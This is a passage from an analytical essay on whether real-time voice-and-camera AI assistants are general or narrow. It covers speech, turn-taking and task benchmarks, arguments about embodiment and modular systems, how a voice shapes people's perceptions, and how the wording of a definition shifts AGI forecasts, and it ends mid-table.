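Big Bench Audio also uses synthetic voices, which are easier to understand than people talking in a café. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) tested speech recognition with real accents, emotions, noise and conversation, and found failures that established tests of clean speech had missed. A model could score 96.6% on clear recordings and still misunderstand a tired person with a strong accent speaking over background noise.

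### Taking turns and handling interruptions

Full-Duplex-Bench tests whether a model speaks at the right time. Its first version has 727 clips, as *DiffuPlex* (2026) reports, and covers four situations:

- **Pauses (353 clips):** the user stops briefly in the middle of a turn, and the model should stay silent.
- **Backchannels (55 clips):** the model should show that it is listening without taking over.
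- **End of a turn (119 clips):** the user finishes, and the model should reply promptly.
- **Interruptions (200 clips):** the user breaks in, and the model should respond to what they say.

The main measure is the *turn-over rate*, the share of clips in which the model takes the turn. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) explains that a high rate is good in the last two situations and bad in the first two. Looking at only one situation can be misleading, because a model that started talking at every silence would get a perfect score for replying when a user finishes but would interrupt everyone who paused to think.

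Recent results come close to that extreme. *D2* (2026) describes a method for turning turn-based models into full-duplex ones and applies it to Qwen3-Omni, an open model from Alibaba. It compares three versions of the result with other systems, including BayLing-Duplex:

| | Qwen3-Omni-D2 | BayLing-Duplex |
|---|---|---|
| Replies when the user finishes | 99.2–100% | 85.7% |
| Average time before that reply | 0.52–0.71 seconds | 5.57 seconds |
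| Responds after an interruption | 99.5% | 100% |
| Stays silent during a synthetic pause | 19.0–25.5% | 72.2% |

The Qwen models replied quickly and almost never missed a turn, but they spoke during 74.5% to 81% of the pauses. BayLing-Duplex did so far less often, but it took more than five seconds to reply, long enough for most users to think the connection had failed. These are research systems, so the results do not show how GPT-Live or its commercial rivals would perform.

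OpenAI says that GPT-Live-1 scores 30 percentage points higher on Full-Duplex-Bench than GPT-Realtime-2.1, one of its turn-based models. It also reports that Speak, which makes a language tutor, found almost 80% fewer interruptions than with earlier systems. Both claims come from companies with a commercial interest, but the improvements are what one would expect from removing the turn detector. OpenAI still warns on its help page that long pauses, noise or other voices can make Live interrupt.

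Version 1.5 of the benchmark adds 498 examples in which people's speech overlaps with the model's, including background speech and side conversations like the friend's remark in the café. Version 2 tests longer conversations, with the voice model GPT-Realtime as the examiner. *Instruct-FD* (2026) objects that using this examiner makes the results harder to reproduce and limits the test to situations it can handle. An examiner that takes turns badly could also make a good assistant seem worse than it is.

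A system can recognise the end of a turn without being a conversational model. *TurnBench* (2026) compared how well 14 systems, from simple rules to full-duplex models, detected ends of turns and interruptions. The best was voice activity projection, a specialised method that predicts who is about to speak. It detected 84.5% of turn endings, with a median delay of 368 milliseconds, and 94.5% of interruptions, with a median delay of 994 milliseconds. Full-duplex models were at some disadvantage because they do not output their turn decisions directly, so testers have to infer them.

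### Completing service tasks by voice

An assistant that converses smoothly can still book the wrong flight, so *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests conversation and task completion together. It adapts a text test, τ²-bench, in which an AI customer-service agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a company's rules and makes changes in the company's computer system. The software can check whether the agent made the right changes, so the agent gets no credit for a pleasant manner alone.

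Each agent's score is the proportion of 278 tasks that it completes on a single attempt. GPT-5 with reasoning, working in text, completed 85%. The voice agents completed between 31% and 51% with clean audio, and between 26% and 38% in realistic conditions, with background noise and a variety of accents. Even the best voice agent in realistic conditions completed less than half as many tasks as GPT-5 did in text.

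The 34-point difference between GPT-5 in text and the best voice agent in clean audio does not isolate the effect of using speech instead of text, because the models are different and the voice agents might have done worse in text too. The decline in noisy conditions is better evidence of trouble with hearing, because the clean and noisy scores both come from voice agents.

Ray and colleagues traced 79% to 90% of the failures they examined to the agents rather than the simulated customers. A small error can make a service call fail. If an agent mishears one letter of a booking code, it may be unable to find the customer, and the rest of the call depends on whether it notices the mistake and asks again. A short reasoning question has no comparable chain of steps, which may be why voice models can do so well on Big Bench Audio and still struggle to handle a refund.

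Later systems have almost certainly improved on these results. OpenAI says that GPT-Live-1, paired with GPT-6 Astra, ranks first on τ³, a newer version of the test that covers airline, retail, telecoms and banking tasks. But Artificial Analysis notes that in its own tests on τ-Voice 2.0, GPT-Live-1 received extra instructions to hand reasoning and tool use to its background model, and faced a simulated caller whose speech was generated live. The other models had only the shared instructions and the standard caller. Artificial Analysis also says in the notes on its *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* that some GPT-Live results came from a single trial, so small differences in rank may be due to chance.

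Artificial Analysis combines several tests into one index. In June, GPT-Realtime-2 ranked first with 77.2%, ahead of xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 with 75.7% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In the November figures that Diario TI reports, Phonic 1 led with 87.1 points, followed by Grok Voice 3.0 (86.9) and GPT-Live-1 with Astra (83.2). No Google model appeared in that comparison.

The ten-point difference between the best scores, recorded five months apart, doesn't measure improvement because the index changed in between. The June index gave equal weight to Big Bench Audio, τ-Voice and part of Full-Duplex-Bench. The later one, described in Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, dropped Full-Duplex-Bench and added people's preferences in live conversations and a measure of task success. A model that interrupts people too often would therefore have lost points directly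 in June, but would lose them in the later index only if the interruptions annoyed the human judges or caused a task to fail.

### Simple visual perception

An assistant can describe a photograph convincingly without seeing it very accurately. Given a photograph of a chess game, it may recognise the board, infer from the clocks and the room that this is a tournament, and discuss typical openings. It can do all of this without seeing which square the black knight is on. Tests of simple perception try to remove such clues from the setting.

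*Vision language models are blind*, a 2024 paper by Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues, used plain geometric figures to test whether leading models could tell if two circles overlapped, count how many times two lines crossed and identify the circled letter in a word. People find these tasks trivial, but the models often got them wrong, even though they did well on tests with photographs and diagrams that sound much harder.

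*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) continued this approach with visual problems that depend as little as possible on language. Leading models at the start of 2026 still did much worse than adults on these problems. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern in the ten-domain test, where it earned some credit for describing pictures and none for reasoning about them.

Several generations of models have appeared since then, but GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result on the grids of ARC-AGI-3 is weak evidence that the problem with sight has gone, because software can give a model the coloured cells as exact values. When someone holds a piece up to a phone camera, the model has to work out its shape from an image that is blurred by the hand's movement and poorly lit.

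None of these tests covers the whole question in the café, because Big Bench Audio, Full-Duplex-Bench and τ-Voice include no images and the perception tests include no conversation. An assistant could do well on all of them and still misidentify the piece someone means by "this".

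## Whether a real-time multimodal assistant is narrow or general

The answer depends partly on which assistant we mean, because products differ and companies keep changing them. Suppose the one in the café is a phone app that sees through the camera, listens, talks, translates and searches the web. A voice model holds the conversation and passes hard questions to a text model about as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Between conversations, the app keeps only a few notes about its user, such as her name and the fact that she is learning chess. It has no body and does nothing until someone addresses it. (The example combines features that ChatGPT offered only in separate voice options.)

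| Definition | Verdict on the assistant | Fact that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth and performance (the Levels of AGI grid) | General, at the Emerging level or higher | It does a very wide range of non-physical tasks at least as well as an unskilled person, but nobody has shown that it matches the median skilled adult on most of them |
| Learning (Chollet and ARC Prize) | Probably not AGI | It can learn a new game during a conversation, but keeps too little to build up a skill that takes people months |
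| Human abilities (the ten-domain score) | Not AGI | It would lose most or all of the 10 points for storing new memories |
| Paid work (OpenAI's Charter) | Not AGI | It waits for instructions and cannot do physical work, and nobody has shown that it outperforms people at most of the rest |
| Human adjustment (Kriuk) | Narrow, though broader than older systems | Developers still choose its settings and instructions |

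Saying that the assistant is not AGI is a weaker claim than saying it is narrow, because it can be less capable than a well-educated adult, or than a whole workforce, and still do thousands of things that a chess engine cannot.

Only the test of human adjustment classes the assistant as narrow. Kriuk argues that the human "has been moved, not removed", because developers still make choices for each new use. He also calls a system "general" only if it forms its own goals, which this assistant does not do.

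The verdict on learning is the least certain. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills and does not specify how long those skills must last. On a generous reading, a game that the assistant learned in ten minutes and forgot by the next day would still count. But ARC Prize wants an AGI to be able to acquire any skill a human can, and people learn a foreign language or a company's accounts by building on what they learned the week before. Burnell and colleagues also think robust behaviour requires keeping new knowledge and skills over time. An assistant that saves a note that the user is learning chess keeps a fact about her, but not any skill it picked up while helping her.

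The verdicts depend on memory, initiative, a body and the work developers do, so giving the assistant another sense, such as smell, would not change any of them.

### Many senses and many tasks

A system with several senses may still be able to do only a few kinds of task. Imagine a device with a microphone, a camera and a small screen that writes down whatever it hears and captions whatever it sees. It handles three modalities (sound, images and text), but it is plainly narrow. If someone pointed it at a chess game and asked "Who is winning?", it could transcribe the question perfectly and caption the board, but not answer the question.

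More conversions between modalities would do little to make an assistant more general. Speech, images and text allow six conversions, such as reading a text aloud or drawing a picture from a spoken description. A machine that performed all six flawlessly could describe the position of every piece on a game board, but it would need a different ability to work out who is winning, because conversion only puts the same information into a different form.

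General intelligence does not require sight or hearing either. Helen Keller lost both before she was two, and went on to earn a university degree and write several books.

Even counting the modalities is not straightforward. Burnell and colleagues point out that people take in text only through another sense, by seeing print or touching braille, whereas a language model receives it directly as tokens. Text, the device's third modality, would therefore not be a separate sense in a person.

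Senses do let the assistant perform some additional tasks. Without a camera, it could not tell the user which piece she is holding. Burnell and colleagues suggest that touch, smell and a sense of temperature could be very useful to a system that helps with cooking, although they say it remains unclear how important these senses are for intelligent behaviour.

They also treat combining the senses as an ability of its own, and recommend testing it for every combination of modalities. Three modalities require four tests, one for each pair and one for all three together. With *n* modalities there are 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 combinations, so five would require 26 tests. When the learner in the café holds up a piece and says "This is the queen?", the assistant has to connect the word "this" with what the camera saw at that moment, which the captioning device never does even though it has both pieces of information.

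### Narrow parts joined together

A sceptic could say that the assistant, too, is only a collection of narrow programs behind a voice interface. For that to be true, the assistant would have to work something like a switchboard connected to, say, ten specialist programs, including a transcriber, an image captioner, a translator, a search engine and a chess engine. It would send each request to the most suitable program and read out the answer.

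| Request | What the answer depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the capital of Peru?" | a search | success |
| "What does that sign say in English?" | reading the image, then translating the words | failure, unless one specialist can pass its result to another |
| "Is this the piece he told me to move?" | the image, the friend's earlier remark and who "he" is | failure |
| "Would moving it lose me the game?" | all of that, and an analysis of the position | failure |

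The engineers could handle the second request by connecting the captioner to the translator. They could add more connections like this, but ten specialists allow 1,013 combinations of two or more, even before counting the different orders in which they could work. Users would keep asking for combinations the engineers had not foreseen.

The practical solution is to add a part that can take results from any of the specialist programs and interpret them together. The system is then more than a set of narrow programs. Most of its breadth comes from this part, which can use the specialist programs' results without being able to do their work itself.

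The café assistant's voice model receives the sound and the camera images, and the text model behind it can reason about a wide range of subjects. But delegating to the text model can lose details such as tone of voice, so the assistant may combine hearing, sight and reasoning less well than a single model would.

A simple experiment could show how well the assistant uses earlier speech to interpret a picture. Testers would keep the picture and the question "Is this the piece he told me to move?" the same, and change only what the friend had said a minute earlier, so that the right answer changes from yes to no. If the assistant's answer changes too, the earlier speech is affecting how it interprets the picture. If its answer stays the same, the result supports the sceptic, at least for that combination. Testers would need to try many combinations, because engineers might have built a special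 connection for one of them.

Separate parts alone cannot make a system narrow, since the human brain also has modules with different functions, as Burnell and colleagues observe. But the brain's modules are interconnected, unlike the switchboard's specialists.

### Whether to judge the model or the system

If the app sends the chess position to an engine and reads out the reply, the system plays chess very well even if its language models play badly. The claim that "the assistant can play chess" is therefore ambiguous, because "the assistant" could mean the models or the whole system.

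Burnell and colleagues recommend judging the system, partly because testing the model alone will become less and less informative and would not show how the product performs when people use it. The person in the café, for example, uses the model only as part of the system.

The drawback, as Burnell and colleagues admit, is that the intelligence credited to a model then varies with its harness. Some tests also become hard to interpret. For example, a test of what a system remembers about historical events measures its ability to search instead if it looks them up online. They therefore say that people compared with the system should at least have the same tools.

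Allowing tools can reverse the result of a comparison between an assistant and people. Suppose the assistant answers 60 of 100 history questions from memory and 85 with a search engine, while educated adults average 50 from memory and 90 with a search engine. In this invented example, the assistant beats the adults when neither has tools and loses when both do. Comparing the assistant's 85 with the adults' 50 would make it look far better, but much of the difference would come from the search engine.

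Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also write that the same foundation model may have a hugely different profile depending on its environment and the tools that developers attach to it. This is one reason to name an assistant's version when judging it, since the text model behind the same voice may change.

Some people use the distinction to defend a model against evidence of its limits. The forum essay *AGI is Here* concedes that Claude and ChatGPT cannot make a peanut butter sandwich, but attributes this more to their harnesses than to the models. It expresses confidence that current models could make sandwiches after a few weeks and "some advances in robotics", though this might take millions of tokens.

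This prediction may be right, but it is about a different system. A robot body is a much larger addition than a search tool, and getting a model to control one well may be most of the difficulty. It would be unfair for the argument's supporters to credit the model with all the system's successes and blame the harness for all its failures, so they need to draw the boundary between the two in the same place for both.

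The system is the right thing to judge when deciding whether to use the assistant. The model is more relevant to a researcher who wants to know how much general ability came from training, and in that case testers should remove whatever tools they can. The table of verdicts covers the system as the user receives it, including the built-in search and the text model but not the friend who corrects its mistakes.

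### The missing body

Most definitions in the table leave out physical tasks, so the assistant's lack of a body directly affects only the verdict on paid work. Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student in computer science at Brown University, thinks physical tasks should be included. In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), he argues that a true AGI must be able to solve problems in the physical world, such as repairing a car, untying a knot or preparing food.

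He claims that many of these problems cannot be turned entirely into words or other symbols. Two people can play a full game of Othello with pen and paper, because the discs and the board only represent the game, but they cannot sweep a floor that way. A system that sweeps floors needs some grasp of the physical world beyond what people have put into words.

In a well-known experiment, researchers trained a language model on sequences of legal Othello moves and found that they could work out the state of the board from the model's internal activity. Some people took this as evidence that language models learn how the world works from text alone. Spiegel replies that a list of Othello moves determines the whole board, but that there is no reason to think a description in words determines the whole physical situation. Later analysis also suggested that the model had learned shortcuts. One treated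 square B4 as empty if B4 had not appeared in the list before A4, which is not true in every game.

Spiegel doubts that adding images and sound solves the problem. He writes that developers often train a separate component for each modality and then connect the components by representing their inputs in a common numerical space. But an image has no single matching text. The same photograph could have the caption "a chess game" or a list of every piece, and a person can carry out the instruction "pick up the queen" with many different movements. The common space leaves out some of these details, so components specialised for text or images have to fill them in. Because developers train those components on different tasks, the assistant may not form a single, consistent concept. For example, it might explain a knot correctly in words but draw a knot that is impossible to tie.

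Spiegel would prefer to start from interaction with the world. He would use one perception system for images, text and video, and one action system for writing, moving objects and navigating. He thinks specialised ways of handling each modality should then emerge from learning. He concedes that this approach would be less efficient and that its commercial value is unclear.

Chen and colleagues argue that general intelligence does not require a body. In a passage that Daily Nous reproduces, they point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that his physical limitations did not make him any less intelligent. They conclude that motor abilities are separable from general intelligence. They add that people would still regard a brain kept alive in a vat as intelligent. Johnson reports a related argument that we consider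 humans generally intelligent even though they cannot control eight arms independently, as octopuses can.

Hawking's case shows that a person can keep general intelligence after losing most physical abilities, but not that a system could acquire it without ever having had a body. When doctors diagnosed his illness at 21, Hawking had spent two decades walking, handling objects and seeing how they behaved, and he could still see and hear afterwards. Will Conner, a commenter on Daily Nous, objects to grouping him with a brain in a vat, because Hawking was always an embodied human being who made his own decisions.

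Hawking also had help from machines and other people, a point Scientific American's *Stephen Hawking, Hawking Incorporated, and the Myth of the Lone Genius* makes in its title. Together with the people who acted on his instructions, he could do a great deal of physical work. The comparison with a language model is closer if we judge him alone, but his early life with a working body still sets him apart.

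Spiegel's argument also has gaps. He requires an AGI to be general "across all domains" and counts physical problems among them, so his conclusion that a disembodied assistant falls short follows largely from his definition. Someone who uses "general intelligence" for thinking alone will not accept that definition. He acknowledges that his claim that language models succeed by memorising abstract rules about symbols is a conjecture. The Othello shortcuts show that a model can learn rules that are not always true, but people also use imperfect rules of thumb about the physical world, and we don't conclude that they have no understanding of it.

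The two sides also disagree about what counts as a world model. According to a passage from the *Nature* article that another Daily Nous commenter quotes, having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Spiegel thinks a true world model would predict the next state of the physical world from its history, which is a more demanding version of the same idea. Both sides should therefore care how well a system predicts physical events unlike anything in its training.

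The café assistant could take a test of this kind without a robot body. The user could hold an unusually tangled headphone cable up to the camera, and the assistant would tell her which loop to pull, watch the result and correct its advice. If it could reliably guide her through unfamiliar knots, it would be hard to argue that it understood nothing about them. Reciting general advice about knots while ignoring the one in front of it would support Spiegel's view. Current models' trouble with simple visual puzzles suggests that the test would be difficult for them.

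The test would also address Conner's version of the argument for embodiment. He thinks that people who say intelligence requires a body usually mean that an intelligent system must get feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it. An assistant with a live camera gets some feedback, although it relies on a person to act for it. The captioning device gets none, because its captions don't affect what it does next.

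Even an assistant with a perfect result could know how to do something without being able to do it. For example, it might be able to teach surgery but not operate. Burnell and colleagues include motor control, of either a body or a robot, in their classification of abilities, so a complete DeepMind profile would still record the assistant's lack of it.

### How a voice changes the impression

People may credit the assistant with more of a mind because they can hear it. Schroeder and Epley (2016), in *Mistaking Minds and Machines*, tested this in four experiments. Participants read or heard the same words and judged whether a person or a computer had created them. They were more likely to infer a human creator when they heard a human voice, even when a computer had generated the script.

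Participants were no more likely to infer a human creator when they watched a subtitled video of someone performing the script than when they only read the text. Hearing the script did make them more likely to do so, but this effect disappeared when the researchers removed natural vocal cues such as changes in pace and intonation.

Assistants no longer have the flat, mechanical voices that lacked many of these cues. In *Talking body* (2024), participants found an older synthetic voice less humanlike than a newer AI voice or a human one. Statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether the newer AI voice and the human voice differed. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025) found that, under certain conditions, listeners could not accurately tell AI-generated voices from recordings of people. They also tended to label cloned voices as human, even though the researchers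 had made the clones cheaply from limited recordings.

Holding a conversation was harder for machines than sounding human. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people correctly identified about 84% of spoken dialogues between a person and a machine but only 70% of those between two people, so they quite often mistook people for machines. Nine AI models that judged the same material averaged 45% overall, compared with 73% for the human judges. The study came out in February 2026, before OpenAI's full-duplex GPT-Live, so people may find the newest assistants harder to spot.

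Researchers know less about how people respond to full-duplex conversation, according to a review of earlier work in *Disclosure By Design* (2026). The review reports that synthetic speech gives people a stronger impression of a person than text does, even when they know the speaker is artificial. It also cites a finding that spoken replies can be more persuasive than the same replies in writing.

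Thinking that a machine resembles a person is different from thinking that it can do many things. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) varied how humanlike a chatbot's design and conversation were in an experiment with about 2,400 people. Those who used the most humanlike version rated it as more humanlike than those who used the least humanlike one, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how intelligent, competent or conscious they thought the chatbot was. The effect on humanlikeness varied by country, with clear increases in Brazil, Germany and the United States. The experiment did not isolate the effect of a voice, which might differ, but it gives some reason to doubt that every feature that makes an assistant seem more human also makes it seem more capable.

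Fluent speech could plausibly still mislead people about an assistant's range. Spiegel notes that we often treat skill with language as a sign of general intelligence. As with chess, the inference is reasonable for people but much less so for machines, which may have acquired the skill in another way.

Researchers could measure how a voice affects an assistant's perceived generality. One group of people would read the assistant's answers, and another would hear the same answers in a natural voice. Both groups would then predict which of 100 new tasks the assistant could do. Suppose the readers expected it to manage 60 and the listeners expected 75, but it managed 55. The voice would have added 15 tasks to the assistant's perceived generality without increasing its measured generality. The listeners' error could be larger in practice, because voice agents have completed far fewer customer-service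 tasks than a leading text model.

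## How the choice of definition moves forecasts

In late October 2026, the dates that well-known forecasting projects gave for the arrival of AGI included 2027, 2030, 2042 and 2050, each in answer to a different question.

The two earliest dates come from Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from volunteers. The 2050 date is the median answer from a panel of AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The remaining date comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. Its newest survey came out in September 2026, but respondents answered it in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

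| Forecast | What has to happen | Who answered, and when | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes four tests, including a Turing test and an old video game | about 1,800 forecasters, late October 2026 | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes four harder tests, including building a model car | about 1,900 forecasters, late October 2026 | November 2030 |
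| AI Impacts' HLMI, as Portfolio reports it | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | AI researchers, in a survey with 1,580 usable responses, December 2024 | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | A commercial system outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | AI experts, April and May 2026 | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

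Under the institute's definition, the system must beat those professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and running it may cost up to five times as much as the human labour.

The experts' median date for AGI, 2050, assumes that it arrives before 2100, which they consider 80% likely. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. On the same assumption, they give a 75% chance of AGI by 2065, so the overall chance would pass 50% only in the late 2050s. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave a median of 2047 on the same assumption.

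Definitions alone cannot explain the order of the dates in the table. HLMI must do physical tasks and cost less than people. The institute's AGI does not have to do physical work, can fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation and can cost more than a person. On most readings HLMI is harder to achieve, yet its forecast date is eight years earlier. The two groups must have had different expectations about progress or understood their questions differently.

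One possible reason is that the institute asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists, so respondents had to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. Questions of this kind are easy to misreport. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its account of an earlier question of this kind after a reader found an error.

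A looser definition can lead researchers to conclude that AGI already exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of them thought it already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The poll was small, but respondents could reasonably say that AGI already exists, because the definition doesn't specify how wide the "wide range" of tasks must be.

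### The easier Metaculus question

Metaculus settles both its questions with lists of tests, which makes it possible to check them against the café assistant. The "weakly general" question originally had the title "Artificial General Intelligence". In that version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, one system has to meet four conditions that a typical college-educated person could easily meet:

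| Condition | The café assistant |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots | Probably could, but untested in this form |
| Score 90% on Winograd schemas, which require the reader to work out what an ambiguous word refers to | Very probably meets it |
| Reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Has the mathematical ability, but the training condition is hard to verify |
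| Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | Untested |

GPT-4.5's success in a text-based Turing test is good evidence on the first condition, although a different format could produce a different result. It may be harder to confirm that a model has met the SAT condition than to build one that meets it. Current models can do mathematics far beyond the SAT, but a model trained on a large part of the internet has probably read more than the nine SAT exams the condition allows, and outsiders usually cannot inspect its training data.

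Montezuma's Revenge is closer to a test of learning. The player has to dodge enemies and collect keys, and can go a long time without scoring any points. GPT-6 Astra learned the games in ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than people, but those games don't advance until the player acts. Montezuma's Revenge keeps moving, so an assistant that needs several seconds to decide on a jump will miss it.

The Metaculus user Anthony (2020) opened the question now titled *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. The median forecast was 2036 in Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) and later moved up to January 2026, as The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported. The question was still open after that month passed.

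More recently, the two Metaculus forecasts have not always moved together. By June 2026, the median on Anthony's question had slipped from October 2027 to June 2028. The median on the harder question was April 2033 in February, when Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* saved a copy, and slightly earlier, February 2033, in June. Better models should bring both events closer, so the slip may mean that forecasters had begun to doubt that anyone would run the older tests, or that the judges would accept the results. By late October both dates were earlier than in June, the harder question's by more than two years.

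The October forecast also gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI had arrived before 23 September 2026, although the question was still open. This is possible because the official date will be the day when the successful system and its abilities became public, so the judges could decide in 2027 that a model from 2026 had qualified.

A developer can also settle the question with a credible statement that its system meets the conditions. Brockman's remark about AGI, "we're there", would not be enough, because he was not referring to these four tests. If people dispute a claim, the question's author and two AI experts decide by majority vote.

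### The harder question and its adversarial Turing test

The tests for the "first general AI system" are ones that at least some humans can complete. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on another prediction site, gives them in full:

| Condition | The café assistant |
|---|---|
| Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | Untested |
| Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions | Needs a robot |
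| Average at least 90% on a large set of exam-style questions in many subjects, compiled by Dan Hendrycks and others | Probably meets it |
| Solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, counting only the first answer | Probably could, but developers now mostly report newer coding tests |

In an *adversarial* Turing test, the judges try to identify the machine by asking difficult questions that favour the human participants. The participants can send each other text, pictures and sound files, as in a messaging app. GPT-4.5 took a much easier test, with short, text-only conversations.

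The café assistant's quick replies and good turn-taking would help little here, because the participants exchange messages instead of talking live. Its ability to interpret images and sound would matter more. A judge could send a drawing of tangled lines and ask which two ends belong to the same line, or a recording and ask which of two notes is higher. Earlier models failed at simple questions like these. The assistant would also have to hide some of its strengths, since a participant who wrote flawless legal advice in twenty languages within seconds would not seem human.

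Passing the test would be better evidence of broad ability than doing well in a short chat, because the judges can choose almost any subject. But the test would still partly measure imitation.

The model car condition is the only one of the eight that requires a robot. Software that could do every office job would not meet that condition, however well it did on the other three.

### One system for all the tests

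Both Metaculus questions require a single "unified" system, to exclude a set of sub-systems that each specialise in one of the tests. The system must be integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question, or to name objects and report its progress aloud while it plays the game or builds the car.

The café assistant would probably qualify even though its two main parts are a voice model and a text model, because neither part specialises in the tests and together they can discuss what the assistant is doing. If its developer attached a program trained only on Montezuma's Revenge, the assistant could start the game and announce the score, but the program would be the kind of specialised sub-system the rule excludes.

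A robot controller would be harder to classify. It would be a specialised part if it could build only this Ferrari, but it would look much more like part of a general system if it could also assemble furniture and repair a bicycle from written instructions.

Requiring success on every test also makes the forecast date later. Suppose that for each of four tests, there is an 80% chance that some AI will be able to pass it by 2030. If the chances were independent, the chance for all four would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. In practice, a better model tends to improve on several tests at once, so the figure would probably be between 41% and 80%. Building one system that can pass all four could take longer still.

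### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts' 2023 survey is the nearest thing to a controlled experiment on how wording affects these forecasts. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, received answers from 2,778 researchers. AI Impacts explains that some of them got the question about HLMI and others a question about "full automation of labour". The two questions have almost the same content:

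| | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| What machines must be able to do | every task | every occupation |
| Standard | better and more cheaply than human workers | better and more cheaply than human workers |
| What to forecast | feasibility, not adoption | feasibility, not adoption |
| Assumption about the world | science continues without major disruption | none stated |
| Questions just before it | no equivalent | dates for four named occupations, and an occupation likely to be among the last |
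| Number of answers | 1,714 | 774 |
| Date with a 10% chance | 2027 | 2037 |
| Date with a 50% chance | 2047 | 2116 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Full automation ought to be feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but the forecast puts it 69 years later. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but discuss several possible explanations.

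The simplest explanation is a framing effect, in which people answer the same question differently depending on its wording. Respondents to the occupation question had just considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone with that job in mind may give a much later date than someone picturing "tasks" in general.

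The gap probably doesn't arise mainly because people associate occupations, but not tasks, with physical work. When asked which occupations would be automated last, respondents most often named ones in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77), which are mostly desk jobs. They also gave AI a 50% chance of being able to install the electrical wiring in a new home within 17 years, long before 2116.

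The instruction about scientific disruption could also matter, because people who answered the occupation question could allow for wars or bans on research. But this would explain most of a 69-year gap only if they thought such disruption very likely.

The most persuasive explanation is that some respondents forecast when machines would actually take over all jobs, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, makes the same mistake when it says that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Language models did most of the report's drafting, and people then checked and revised it. Since a careful report misread the question, busy researchers filling in a survey could have done so too.

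The 10% dates are only ten years apart. Both groups thought an early date was possible, but the people asked about occupations gave very late dates a much higher probability than the other group did. This would make sense if they were thinking of one job that is especially hard to automate, or of laws that would keep people employed.

The gap has narrowed from 104 years in the 2022 survey to 69 in 2023 and 56 in the newest one, which gave 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for all occupations. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey are still unsure what causes the gap.

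Forecasters can avoid confusing ability with use by giving a separate date for each. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He also gives a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs within ten years of reaching that point. A reader interested in unemployment would therefore look about a decade past the date for ability.

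### How the question asks for a date

The format of the answer can matter as much as the definition. In the 2023 survey, half the respondents estimated the chance of HLMI by fixed future dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. The other half gave the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The 50% date was 34 years away in the first format and 17 in the second. Grace and colleagues combined the two results with equal weight because they did not know which was more accurate.

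Grace and colleagues calculated the year 2047 by fitting a curve to each person's three estimates and averaging the curves, so it is not a typical researcher's answer. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement.

These choices make the exact year less meaningful, but the trend is more informative because the surveys used similar methods. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier.

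### The same beliefs with different dates

Two people can agree completely about how AI will develop and still give different dates for AGI. Suppose both expect four abilities to improve by five points a year until they reach 100, the level of a skilled professional:

| | 2026 | 2029 | 2032 | 2035 | 2038 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 95 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reasoning | 85 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
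| Vision | 70 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Memory | 30 | 45 | 60 | 75 | 90 |
| **Average** | **70** | **82.5** | **90** | **93.75** | **97.5** |
| **Lowest** | **30** | **45** | **60** | **75** | **90** |

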